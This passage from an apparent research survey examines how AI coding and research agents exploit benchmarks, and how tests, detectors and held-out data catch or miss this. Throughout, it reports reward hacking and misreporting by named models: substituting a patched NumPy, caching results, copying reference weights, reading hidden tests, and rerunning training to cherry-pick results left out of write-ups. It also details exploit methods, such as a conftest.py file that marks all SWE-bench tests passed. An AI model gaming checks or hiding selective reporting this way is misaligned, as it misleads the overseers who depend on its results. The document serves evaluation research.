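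To succeed, the code must pass the same unit tests as the developers' version, and a language model running on the modified system must do as well as before on a standard benchmark. The system must also be no more than about 2% slower than with the developers' code, both in producing the first word of an answer and in producing each later word.

Across five models, an average of 43% of attempts passed all the unit tests, but only 19% succeeded overall. The best model, Qwen3.5, solved eight of the 31 tasks. More than half of the programs that passed every unit test made the language model less accurate. The tests had evidently missed small numerical errors that became important after many layers of calculation.

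Huang and colleagues argue that such a system is hard to cheat because a gain in its overall speed is one that users would notice. This argument is convincing for exploits that skip work. A GPU kernel that returned old memory would soon ruin the language model's answers, and hiding work from a timer around one function would not make the answers arrive sooner.

However, whole-system tests are less sensitive to changes in a single kernel. If a GPU kernel takes up 5% of the total running time, doubling its speed saves only 2.5% of that total. Making it 30% slower adds 1.5%, which is within the 2% allowance. Whole-system tests are therefore better at detecting fake speedups than at ranking legitimate kernels, and they are too slow to run on thousands of attempts. As with slow proof checkers, developers could reserve them for candidates that pass a faster test.

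### What finite tests can establish

All these benchmarks still judge correctness from a limited number of runs. A program that gives a wrong answer on a share p of the inputs the harness might draw passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After five passes, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 45%, and after a hundred, that it is below about 3%. These guarantees are weak, though in practice one test can cover a great deal because each input may contain millions of numbers.

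For the simplest operations, testing can be complete. ReLU treats each number separately, and there are only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) different 32-bit patterns, so three inputs of the benchmark's size can include them all. If the program treats every position alike, passing such a test proves it correct. An operation on two numbers has 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take nearly 11.5 billion inputs of that size.

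The probability formula also doesn't cover inputs that the harness never draws. Zhang and colleagues found an example among the 453 fast GPU kernels that had passed their hidden tests. The task takes a large square table of predictions and a list of targets, each of which is 1 or −1. It multiplies each prediction by the target for its column, subtracts the product from 1, replaces negative results with 0 and averages the results. A kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 used the target for the row instead.

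Matching the targets to rows instead of columns gives the wrong answer for a small table. If both rows contain the predictions 0.9 and 0.1, and the targets are 1 and −1, the correct average is 0.6, but the faulty program gives 1.0. The benchmark's table, however, has over a billion independent random entries, so the average depends almost entirely on how many targets are 1, which is the same for rows and columns. For the original inputs, the two answers typically differ by about 0.00001, a hundredth of the tolerance. Multiplying the inputs by 3 or −1 keeps them independent, so none of the hidden versions could reveal the mistake, though a table with a pattern in its columns would have.

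A stricter tolerance doesn't always help, because it can also reject correct programs, whose results differ slightly from the reference. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, GPT-5.5's success rate on single operations fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x because the tighter limit removed many slow but legitimate programs that add up long lists. Gao and colleagues use a more careful rule, calculating the reference with 64-bit numbers and setting a different limit for each number format. For results close to zero, where a harmless rounding error can be large in relative terms, they count the errors and allow up to twice as many as a CPU makes at the same precision.

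Code review can catch errors that tests miss, but reviewers also make mistakes. Two language models reviewed the 453 fast kernels. Both flagged the same six, and Zhang and colleagues judged four of these to be real exploits. Claude alone flagged eight more, which the team describes as incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the tolerance. Those eight are also wrong, so the published figure of four undercounts the faulty kernels.

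One of the four, however, appears legitimate. It calculates running products along a row of numbers, stops when the product reaches zero, and leaves the rest of the row at zero. This gives the right answer unless an infinity or NaN comes later in the row. Zhang and colleagues write that a long run of inputs above 1 would break it, but finite inputs cannot change a product that has reached zero, and the calculation does not stop before then.

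A proof of equivalence could settle such disputes. As Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, but a proof may still be possible for a particular GPU kernel with fixed input sizes. The theorem would have to allow for rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Most good optimizations reorder operations like this, so the optimized kernel's output usually does not exactly equal the original program's.

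A useful theorem would instead show that both programs compute the same formula in exact arithmetic, and would limit how far rounding can move the result. For a sum of about a million positive 32-bit numbers, the standard bound on the rounding error is about 6% if the program adds them one after another, and about 0.0001% if it adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. GPUs naturally work in the second way, so the optimized program may have a smaller error bound than a simple loop.

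Such a proof would fail for the program that confused rows with columns. It would also fail for the ReLU shortcut, unless the specification ruled out negative inputs. For running products, the theorem would need to specify whether inputs can be infinite. Writing down these conditions would be useful even without a proof, since models have to guess them in KernelBench from the code that generates the test data.

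The proof would still depend on the compiler and the processor behaving as the theorem assumes. It also would not cover running time, so Nvidia's protections for the timer would still be necessary.

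## Code optimization judged by a repository's tests

A GPU kernel usually replaces one operation, so a harness can compare its output with that of a short reference program. When an agent speeds up part of a whole repository, its changes are harder to check. Other programs depend on a numerical library like NumPy in ways its developers can't list, so there is no complete record of what a faster version must preserve. Benchmarks therefore rely on tests.

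Researchers have long known that tests let wrong code through. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes GenProg, an early system that evolved programs automatically. Given a sorting task, it produced a program that returned an empty list, as the Dafny sorting program did. In 2023, EvalPlus added many more tests to HumanEval, a popular set of small coding problems, and many previously accepted programs failed them. *EvoCodeBench* (2026) lists later benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new problems, and SWE-bench, which uses real repositories. Newer versions of SWE-bench have also had faults. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin report that the SWE-Bench Pro score of a model in training at the company Poolside rose 20% over a weekend. The task files still contained the repositories' version history.

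### What GSO asks for

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents 102 tasks from ten projects, including NumPy and the data library pandas. Each task is based on a change an expert developer made to speed up the project. The agent receives the code from before that change and a script with an example workload. It has to make the script run faster without altering what the code does.

The harness then runs several tests, most of which the agent has not seen. Each test times a workload and compares the output with a saved correct result. A language model wrote these tests, and people reviewed the tasks. Another benchmark, SWE-fficiency, checks correctness with the project's own tests and measures speed only on the script the agent has seen.

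A GSO patch succeeds if it passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95% of the expert version's speed. In May 2025, no model succeeded on more than 5% of tasks. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41% by April 2026.

### Why passing the tests is weak evidence

Developers mostly write tests to catch ordinary mistakes, which tend to show up on many inputs. An optimizer earns its reward by removing work, and the easiest work to remove is whatever the tests don't check. This small Python class saves a total so that it never has to add up the same prices twice:

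```
class Basket:
    def __init__(self, prices):
        self.prices = prices
        self.saved = None

    def total(self):
        if self.saved is None:
            self.saved = sum(self.prices)
        return self.saved

b = Basket([2, 3])
b.total()             # 5
b.total()             # 5, without adding anything up
b.prices.append(4)
b.total()             # still 5, but the answer is now 9
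```

A test could create a million random baskets and check each one's total, and every total would be correct. The fault appears only when the prices change after the first call. A sound version would discard the saved total whenever the prices changed.

Saved results, or caches, also distort timing. If a harness calls `total` 100 times on the same basket and takes the average, the class looks almost 100 times as fast as it is on a new basket. When Shetty and colleagues were building GSO, some early tests repeated calls with the same arguments and models saved the outputs, so the team moved the repetition outside the test scripts.

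In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 100 SWE-fficiency tasks. A GPT-5.1 agent that received only timing feedback seemed to match the experts on 62 of them. A detector flagged 18 of the 62 patches as exploits, and 14 of those 18 kept results or other data from one run to the next. When the team reran the agent with a script that timed only the first run, its apparent successes fell to 49 and the flagged patches to three. The number of unflagged successes hardly changed, going from 44 to 46.

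Tests may also check only part of an output. One sample GSO test replaces words in more than a thousand strings but compares only the shape of the result and its first five entries. A function that processed only the first five strings and returned the rest unchanged would pass it.

A test suite can also omit whole kinds of input. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, but it also accepted invalid programs, such as one with a `break` outside any loop. The suite checks only that valid programs run correctly. Nothing in this case suggests cheating, but an optimizer could delete a compiler's error checks without lowering its score on such a suite.

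Ordinary unit tests are also poor at measuring speed, because they rarely give the optimized code much to do. Chen and colleagues reran the experts' patches from three benchmarks three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The median gain was 0.03% on SWE-Perf, which takes its timing tests from the projects' existing unit tests. In every run, 11 of its 140 patches met the benchmark's own standard, compared with 411 of 498 for SWE-fficiency, which uses workloads that people chose to measure speed.

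### The November 2025 count

The original GSO paper said that the benchmark's test suite detected exploits at the time. About five months after releasing GSO, its makers reported in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) that on average 30% of a model's solutions were exploits, and that 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests.

Both percentages are shares of all attempted tasks, so the tests stopped exploits in about 12% of attempts, or two-fifths of the exploits. The post's opening figure of "up to 30%" of a model's attempts being exploits that the tests miss is for the worst model, OpenAI's o3, not the average. The share of accepted patches that are exploits must be higher than 18%, because some attempts fail the tests. If 70% of attempts passed, as Claude 4.0's did in the original paper, about a quarter of accepted patches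 would be exploits.

The forum version of the post, *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, works through four cases:

- o3 added a file that Python runs automatically at startup. The file hid the repository's copy of NumPy and loaded another installed copy, which o3 had modified. The benchmark never ran the code it was supposed to measure.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, so that the program could copy the rows as one block. It checked only the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes this check, and the program returns row 3 in place of row 7.
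- A Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a data-checking library, by deleting the code that registers new types of object. Creating the objects became much faster, but programs could no longer save them with Python's standard `pickle` tool.
- GPT-5 replaced NumPy's exponential function with a wrapper that looks up answers for 16-bit numbers in a table.

The GPT-5 case is less clear than the others. The table covers all 65,536 possible 16-bit patterns, so its values should be right. The objection is that the wrapper speeds up only the case that some tests use and drops other features of NumPy's built-in functions. A careful programmer might have used the same table inside the original function.

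### What the 95% threshold removes

When Shetty and Jain counted only patches that also met the 95% speed threshold, exploits fell to between 1% and 5% of attempts. They conclude that most exploits are crude tricks that don't reach expert speed.

GSO's scoring formula helps here because it takes the harmonic mean of the speeds on the different tests, which depends mostly on the slowest results. Suppose an expert makes five workloads four times as fast, while an agent makes one of them 1,000 times as fast and leaves the other four unchanged. Relative to the expert, the agent's speeds are 250, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. Their harmonic mean is 5/(1/250 + 4 × 4), or 0.31, so the patch fails. With a geometric mean, which KernelBench-Verified uses, it would score 0.995 and pass.

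However, the fall in the rate is partly arithmetic. Patches that pass both the tests and the speed threshold are a subset of those that pass the tests, so their share of all attempts can't be higher. The share of *successes* that are exploits is more informative, and it can be large. In results from Deng and colleagues, Kimi-K2 succeeded on ten of the 102 tasks, but a combined detector flagged six of those successes as exploits. The exploits were 6% of its attempts but 60% of its successes. For GPT-5.1, run with the same standard agent software, the detector flagged one of 21 successes. On the GSO leaderboard, the correction moved o3 from second place to sixth.

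The threshold is also reliable only if the expert's speedup can be reproduced on the machine in use. Chen and colleagues found that only 39 of GSO's 102 expert patches met the benchmark's standard in all their runs. If an expert's change gives a speedup of only 1.05x on a particular machine, the original code already runs at 95.2% of the expert's speed, so a patch that does nothing would succeed under the published formula.

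### How far to trust the detector

The detector is a language model, GPT-5, which receives the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a rubric that distinguishes improvement from cheating. It judges each patch several times independently, and the majority decides. Voting reduces random errors but can't correct a mistake that GPT-5 makes every time.

Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which helps reduce false alarms. But they give no error rate, and checking flagged patches can't show how many exploits the detector missed, so the 30% figure could be too high or too low. They also acknowledge that what counts as an exploit can be surprisingly unclear, and they expect better models to exploit the tests in subtler ways.

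Gabor and colleagues compared how accurately held-out tests and language-model judges detect cheating, though on contest problems rather than repositories. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Human reviewers classed seven of these as clear cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the program. Three more were heuristics, which work for some inputs and guess for the rest. The other four were honest attempts, three of them too slow and one missing an edge case. Three other heuristic programs, all by Claude, passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the problems' test cases were poorly spread.

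As the judge, GPT-5 missed two cases of clear cheating and raised three false alarms on 308 submissions from two of the agents. Four of these five errors involved nine ambiguous problems, whose tests contradict the instructions or reject valid answers. On the other problems, it caught every known case and raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues call the judges highly effective, but those problems had only four known cases. They report 12 cheating cases overall, although their tables add up to 11. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only submissions that some detector had flagged, so the count probably leaves out any exploit that every detector missed.

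The same accuracy may not hold for GSO, because a contest solution fits in one file and has a precise problem statement, whereas a GSO patch may change several files in a large project. Gabor and colleagues note that another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, found its judges substantially worse on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

### A gap that widens with more search

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, tested whether long searches make the problem worse. The company Weco AI ran the study, and Zhao and colleagues reprint it in full. They gave one search agent three models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. Each run lasted 100 steps. At each step, the agent edited the code, saw a public score and chose which version to develop further. A private score, which it never saw, measured something closer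 to real use:

| Tasks | Public score | Private score | Public gain without a private gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 GPU kernels from KernelBench | Speed of the GPU kernel alone | Training speed of a full model that uses it | 73.8% |
| 10 problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing | Results on a few cases | Results on the full hidden set | 46.8% |

On the GPU tasks, the gap between public and private success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100.

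The paper counts any public gain without a private gain as reward hacking, which is too broad. If an operation takes up 2% of a model's training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1%, and a small timing error can hide that, so a real improvement would count as a hack. The 73.8% is better read as the share of optimizations whose public gains didn't carry over, for whatever reason.

Similarly, the growth of the gap does not show that longer searches favor exploits. If about 60% of public gains failed to carry over at every search length, the gap would still rise from 26.4 to 57.8 points as the share of tasks with any public gain rose from 44% to 96%. To show that longer searches favor exploits, the study would need to report what share of public gains failed at each step, or have people read the code.

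*SpecBench* provides more direct evidence in a single example. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to write a C compiler and gave them visible tests. One search produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then replaced it with a 2,900-line table of saved answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare in the benchmark. Most programs that did worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones had features that worked separately but not together.

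Asking the agent to look for exploits in its own work gave inconsistent results. In the workshop study, the failure rate on GPU tasks fell from 78.5% to 61.5% when the agent reviewed its progress after a random 15% of steps, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps didn't help. Reviewing every new best score lowered the rate to 59.1% on GPU tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

More optimization doesn't always mean more exploits. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrote their own supporting software, with versions selected by numerical score. Later versions cheated less on GPU tasks that were not used for selection. The study couldn't identify which changes reduced the cheating.

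### Comparing the remedies

Hidden workloads, like hidden inputs for GPU kernels, prevent an agent from fitting its code to one script, but they catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. Showing the agent more tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

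Optimization has an advantage over most programming tasks because the old code already gives the right answers. Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so nobody has to write down the expected results. GSO's tests do this in a limited way, using fixed inputs and sometimes comparing only part of the output. Property-based testing generates inputs from a rule and checks that a property holds for each one, such as that both versions return the same rows.

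The rule for generating inputs matters more than the number of inputs. On a table of 10,000 rows, Claude's three-point check would wrongly accept a list of 100 random row numbers about once in 100 million tries. But if the generator starts with 100 consecutive numbers and swaps two of them at random, the check wrongly accepts the list 94% of the time, so a comparison with the old code exposes the fault almost at once. For the basket, the generator would have to produce sequences of actions, including price changes, as well as starting data.

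| Exploit | Hidden workloads | Old and new code on generated inputs | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved basket total | Catch it if prices change between calls | Catches it if the generator changes prices | Shows a cache that nothing clears |
| Three-point check | Random lists almost never catch it | Nearly consecutive lists catch it | Shows that most numbers go unread |
| Deleted Pydantic feature | Catch it if a workload saves an object | Catches it if the comparison includes saving | Shows the deletion |
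| Substituted NumPy | Miss it if the other copy works | Misses it if the other copy works | Shows the startup file |

Code review covers all four, which is why GSO added it, but it is the least exact of the three methods. A mechanical check is better where possible; for instance, a harness could confirm which copy of NumPy Python has loaded. Generated tests can check most behavior, leaving reviewers to look for deleted features and tampering with the harness.

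Some disputes will remain even if everyone understands the code. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found agents that passed hidden correctness tests by working out how the benchmark used the program and tailoring the code to that use. They propose replacing the test data with equivalent data and counting only speedups that persist, but they point out that tailoring code to one fixed workload can be good engineering. Under GSO's instructions, agents must not over-optimize for the inputs in the script, so a shortcut for those inputs breaks the rules, though it might be useful to a company that runs the same job every night.

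## Leakage and evaluation bugs in machine learning research

When an agent speeds up existing code, the old version supplies the right answers. Machine learning research has no such reference, so researchers usually check a new model on a held-out test set, which is a set of examples they keep back while building the model. This check fails when data leakage occurs, meaning the model has benefited from information it would not have in real use. Leakage is older than AI agents and is usually accidental, but an agent searching for a high score can find and exploit it.

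### 76% accuracy on random numbers

The user guide of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, demonstrates leakage on a table of 200 rows and 10,000 columns, or features, filled with random numbers. Each row also has a random label, 0 or 1. The features contain no information about the labels, so no method can expect more than 50% accuracy on new rows. The guide then makes a common mistake:

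1. It picks the 25 features most strongly related to the labels across all 200 rows.
2. It sets 50 rows aside for testing and trains a model on the other 150.
3. It measures the model's accuracy on the 50 test rows.

The model gets 76% of the test rows right. Guessing would do that well only about once in 6,500 tries. In the guide, splitting the rows first and picking the features using only the training rows lowers accuracy to 50%.

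Selecting features using all the rows inflates test accuracy because, among 10,000 random features, some will correlate with the labels by chance. Over n rows, a random feature's correlation with the labels typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.07 for 200 rows. For the best 25 of 10,000, the difference is at least three times as large, or about 0.21. Since all 200 rows were used in the selection, this chance correlation is also present in the test rows, and a model that combines the 25 weakly correlated features can do well on them. If only the training rows are used, the selected features correlate even more strongly with the labels in those rows, but their correlation in the test rows averages zero.

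With 20,000 rows, the same selection would produce correlations of only about 0.02. This kind of leakage is therefore most harmful in fields where studies have few subjects and many measurements, such as genetics and brain imaging.

### Leakage in 30 scientific fields

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 22 papers, from 17 fields, that reported errors in how a field used machine learning. Together, the papers identified 294 faulty studies, and all 22 papers reported leakage. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 faulty studies.

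These totals don't show how common leakage is in science as a whole. Researchers may be more likely to review a field when they already suspect a problem, and one review of 171 law papers supplied 156 of the 648 cases. The listed rates range from 18 of 122 papers in a neuroimaging review to all 17 in a satellite imaging review. The counts could also be too low, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

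Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three groups. In the first, training and test data aren't properly separated, as in the example with random numbers. In the second, the model uses a feature that gives away the answer. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. In the third, the test data don't represent the cases the scientific claim is about. One study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested its model on other images from patients in the training data.

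They also reexamined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset with its missing values already filled in, and the fourth had used features that stood in for the outcome. Once these errors were corrected, the complex models had no substantial advantage. None of the errors was visible in the text of the papers.

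Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leakage when they publish. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, recommends a similar questionnaire for its field. It also notes that most demonstrations of leakage come from research on methods, not from trials that follow new patients.

### Copied weights in RE-Bench

AI agents have found more direct ways to get a good score. One of the seven research engineering tasks in METR's RE-Bench is to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing language model. The score depends on the script's running time. A run is valid only if the final weights, the numbers that training adjusts, differ from those of a reference model by less than 5.3 in total.

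The reference model's weights are on the same machine. A script that copies them takes almost no time and produces a difference of zero, so it passes the check without training anything. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited this task in almost every run, though the rate was much lower across tasks in general. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites METR as finding reward hacking in more than 30% of evaluation runs by o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

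A software engineer later repeated the fine-tuning task ten times with o3, and a language-model judge marked all ten runs as exploits. Telling the model not to copy the reference weights made no difference. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the exploits to three runs in ten, but presenting the task as a colleague's request for help brought the exploits back. The samples are small and the judge had undergone little testing, but a drop from ten exploits to three is unlikely to be due to chance.

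Changing the check would be more reliable than changing the prompt. The harness could run the finished script on a second training file and keep the matching reference weights elsewhere. A script that copied the original reference weights would then return the wrong ones. An agent could still skip some of the training if the result stayed within the tolerance.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which compiles results from METR's logs, reports a success rate of 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 97% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. But a success rate is informative only if someone has decided which passes to disallow, and METR (2026) found that this decision could change a result drastically.

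While estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

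| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids that assumption but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

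### An agent that audits benchmarks

METR looked for cheating after the model had run, whereas Wang and colleagues tried to find the loopholes beforehand. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark in three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs submissions and computes scores. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw, including answers that the tested model can reach and results that a submission can alter. Finally, it writes a program that earns the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must use the benchmark's official starting point and only the information and actions available to a model under test.

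BenchJack found working exploits for all ten benchmarks in the study and reached near-perfect scores on nine. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the exploit is nine lines long. The harness restores the project's known test files before it runs them but does not remove new files. The testing tool automatically loads a file named `conftest.py`, so a submission can add one that changes every test result to "passed".

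BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws. A coding agent compiled this list, so the count is less certain than the ten exploits, whose scores showed that they worked. Some of the flaws affect only one task or can't be exploited on their own.

The audit shows only what a model could do, but there are also real cases. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues write that it got about a quarter of its correct answers by reading the fixes in the project's version history. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%.

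A second agent patched each benchmark, which stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to basic design choices that a patch can't undo, such as running the agent and the scoring code in the same environment.

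They continued with the four benchmarks that had responded well: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. These rates don't show whether the repaired benchmarks still accept honest solutions. When Zhong and colleagues ran a similar loop on KernelBench, the checker that stopped every attack also rejected every honest solution, so repaired benchmarks need to be tested with honest solutions too.

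### Selecting experiments by test score

Benchmarks like these have a fixed score that a system can exploit. An "AI scientist" system has more freedom because it chooses its own experiments and writes a paper about them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics and reporting only favorable results.

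They invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Each example is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape.

Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to detect leakage. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned the rule perfectly should match only about 80% of them. A clearly higher score means the system had access to the test labels. Like the minimum running time of a GPU kernel, this ceiling can be used to identify an impossible result without knowing how the system produced it.

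Neither system accessed the test data during training, but both sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data provided without mentioning it in the papers they wrote. Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse of metrics, though the systems sometimes replaced the requested metric or were influenced by the order of the options in the prompt. The systems tended to pick benchmarks with high published scores or the first few on the list, rather than favoring those on which their own methods did well.

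The serious fault was in how the systems chose which experiments to report. Both gave their internal selection step access to test results, which favored experiments with high test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. This makes the test set part of the search. Suppose a system tries 20 worthless methods, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors are independent. The best will score about 53% on average with 1,000 test examples, and about 63% with 50. The inflation on a large test set is small, but many of the improvements reported in machine learning papers are also small.

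Luo and colleagues also asked a language model to find these faults from the systems' output. Its yes-or-no judgments were correct 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. As in the civil war studies, the text of a paper revealed little about how the results were produced.

### What two models left out of their write-ups

Epoch AI tested more recent models in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

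On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and counted only the permitted part of the method. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported gains. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose results vary slightly by chance, and reported the better ones. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Both also presented the methods as more original than they were.

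The scores were real measurements, but the reports left out how many runs each had come from. If results vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Owen and Bye could discount the gains because they had the full transcripts. They leave open how far the models meant to deceive, though the transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores.

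The test covered only one research problem, and newer models made its results harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, which had probably been in its training data. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but didn't credit the method in its write-up. The score is a fair measure of how well the model can implement a known idea, but leakage makes it a less reliable measure of invention.

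### No second proof kernel

All of these cases resemble a misformalization, in that the score is correct but is the answer to a different question.

| Result | What the score measured | What a reader would assume | What would reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% accuracy on random numbers | Accuracy on rows that helped choose the features | Accuracy on new rows | New rows |
| Very fast fine-tuning in RE-Bench | Time to copy finished weights | Time to train a model | A second training file |
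| Near-perfect score on SWE-bench | Tests recorded as passed | Bugs fixed | Test results recorded where the submission can't change them |
| Best rerun in Epoch AI's test | One lucky run | The method's usual effect | New runs, with their number fixed in advance |

The last column shows how machine learning differs from formal proving. An independent checker can recheck a Lean proof within minutes, but rerunning the same code on the same data in machine learning doesn't provide a comparable check. Repeating the three steps of the random-number example with a second library will also produce accuracy far above chance, because the fault is in the procedure. Someone has to inspect the procedure or collect new evidence.

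A program cannot decide in general what counts as leakage. For example, whether a model can fairly use a drug prescription as an input depends on when the doctor will use the prediction, and only someone who knows the medical purpose can judge that. Checking that a Lean theorem matches its English source takes similar judgment, but in machine learning the data and the procedure can be wrong as well as the statement.

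Leakage also differs in intent, because a researcher can leak data accidentally by calling two ordinary functions in the wrong order, while a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes skill and effort. Reminders and checklists can therefore prevent much of the leakage that people cause. They would be less effective against an agent that knowingly exploits a loophole, as Fable 5 did with its reruns.

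### Are held-out data and replication enough?

Many researchers would reply that science already has the necessary protections, because a false result should fail on unused data or when another team repeats the work. Prediction contests are good evidence for this view. An independent organizer withholds the test data until the end, so contestants can't use it to select features or methods. The same arrangement would have exposed the random-number model and removed the selection bias in both AI scientist systems.

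Kapoor and Narayanan object that most scientists usually have the whole dataset from the start, including the part they will later call held out. Even data that stays secret can share a flaw with the training data. For example, models that learned to recognize pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on images from another hospital, and further tests at the first hospital would not have revealed the problem.

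Held-out data also loses its value with use. Each time a system adjusts its method in response to a test score, some information about the test set leaks into the method. An organizer can slow this by limiting submissions, but an agent may make hundreds of attempts.

Keeping tests hidden does not protect a benchmark if its harness is open to attack, as GSO's was. The nine-line exploit for SWE-bench works regardless of what the hidden tests contain, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to read hidden tests from inside the evaluation.

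Replications also vary in strength. Rerunning the original code on the original data reproduces any leakage exactly. The civil war papers had passed review at leading journals, and their results failed only when Kapoor and Narayanan examined the code and corrected the procedure. Repeating an experiment from scratch is a stronger test, but it can take a lot of computing time. Each of Epoch AI's two main runs used up to 3,000 GPU-hours to test a single idea.

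Expert judgment is another safeguard, especially for work without a simple score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that most evidence of progress in automated research comes from narrow tasks with easily verified results. Based on early evidence from two case studies, it concludes that agents can't yet do open-ended research.

The reply is therefore right about what would expose most false results, but only if someone does the work. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code of AI-generated research, which could help reviewers decide what to replicate. Suppose 20 of 100 papers are faulty, and a language-model auditor correctly classifies 74% of both the faulty and the sound papers. It would flag about 36 papers, 15 of them faulty. Replicating those 36 would take about a third of the effort of replicating all 100, but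 would miss five faulty papers.
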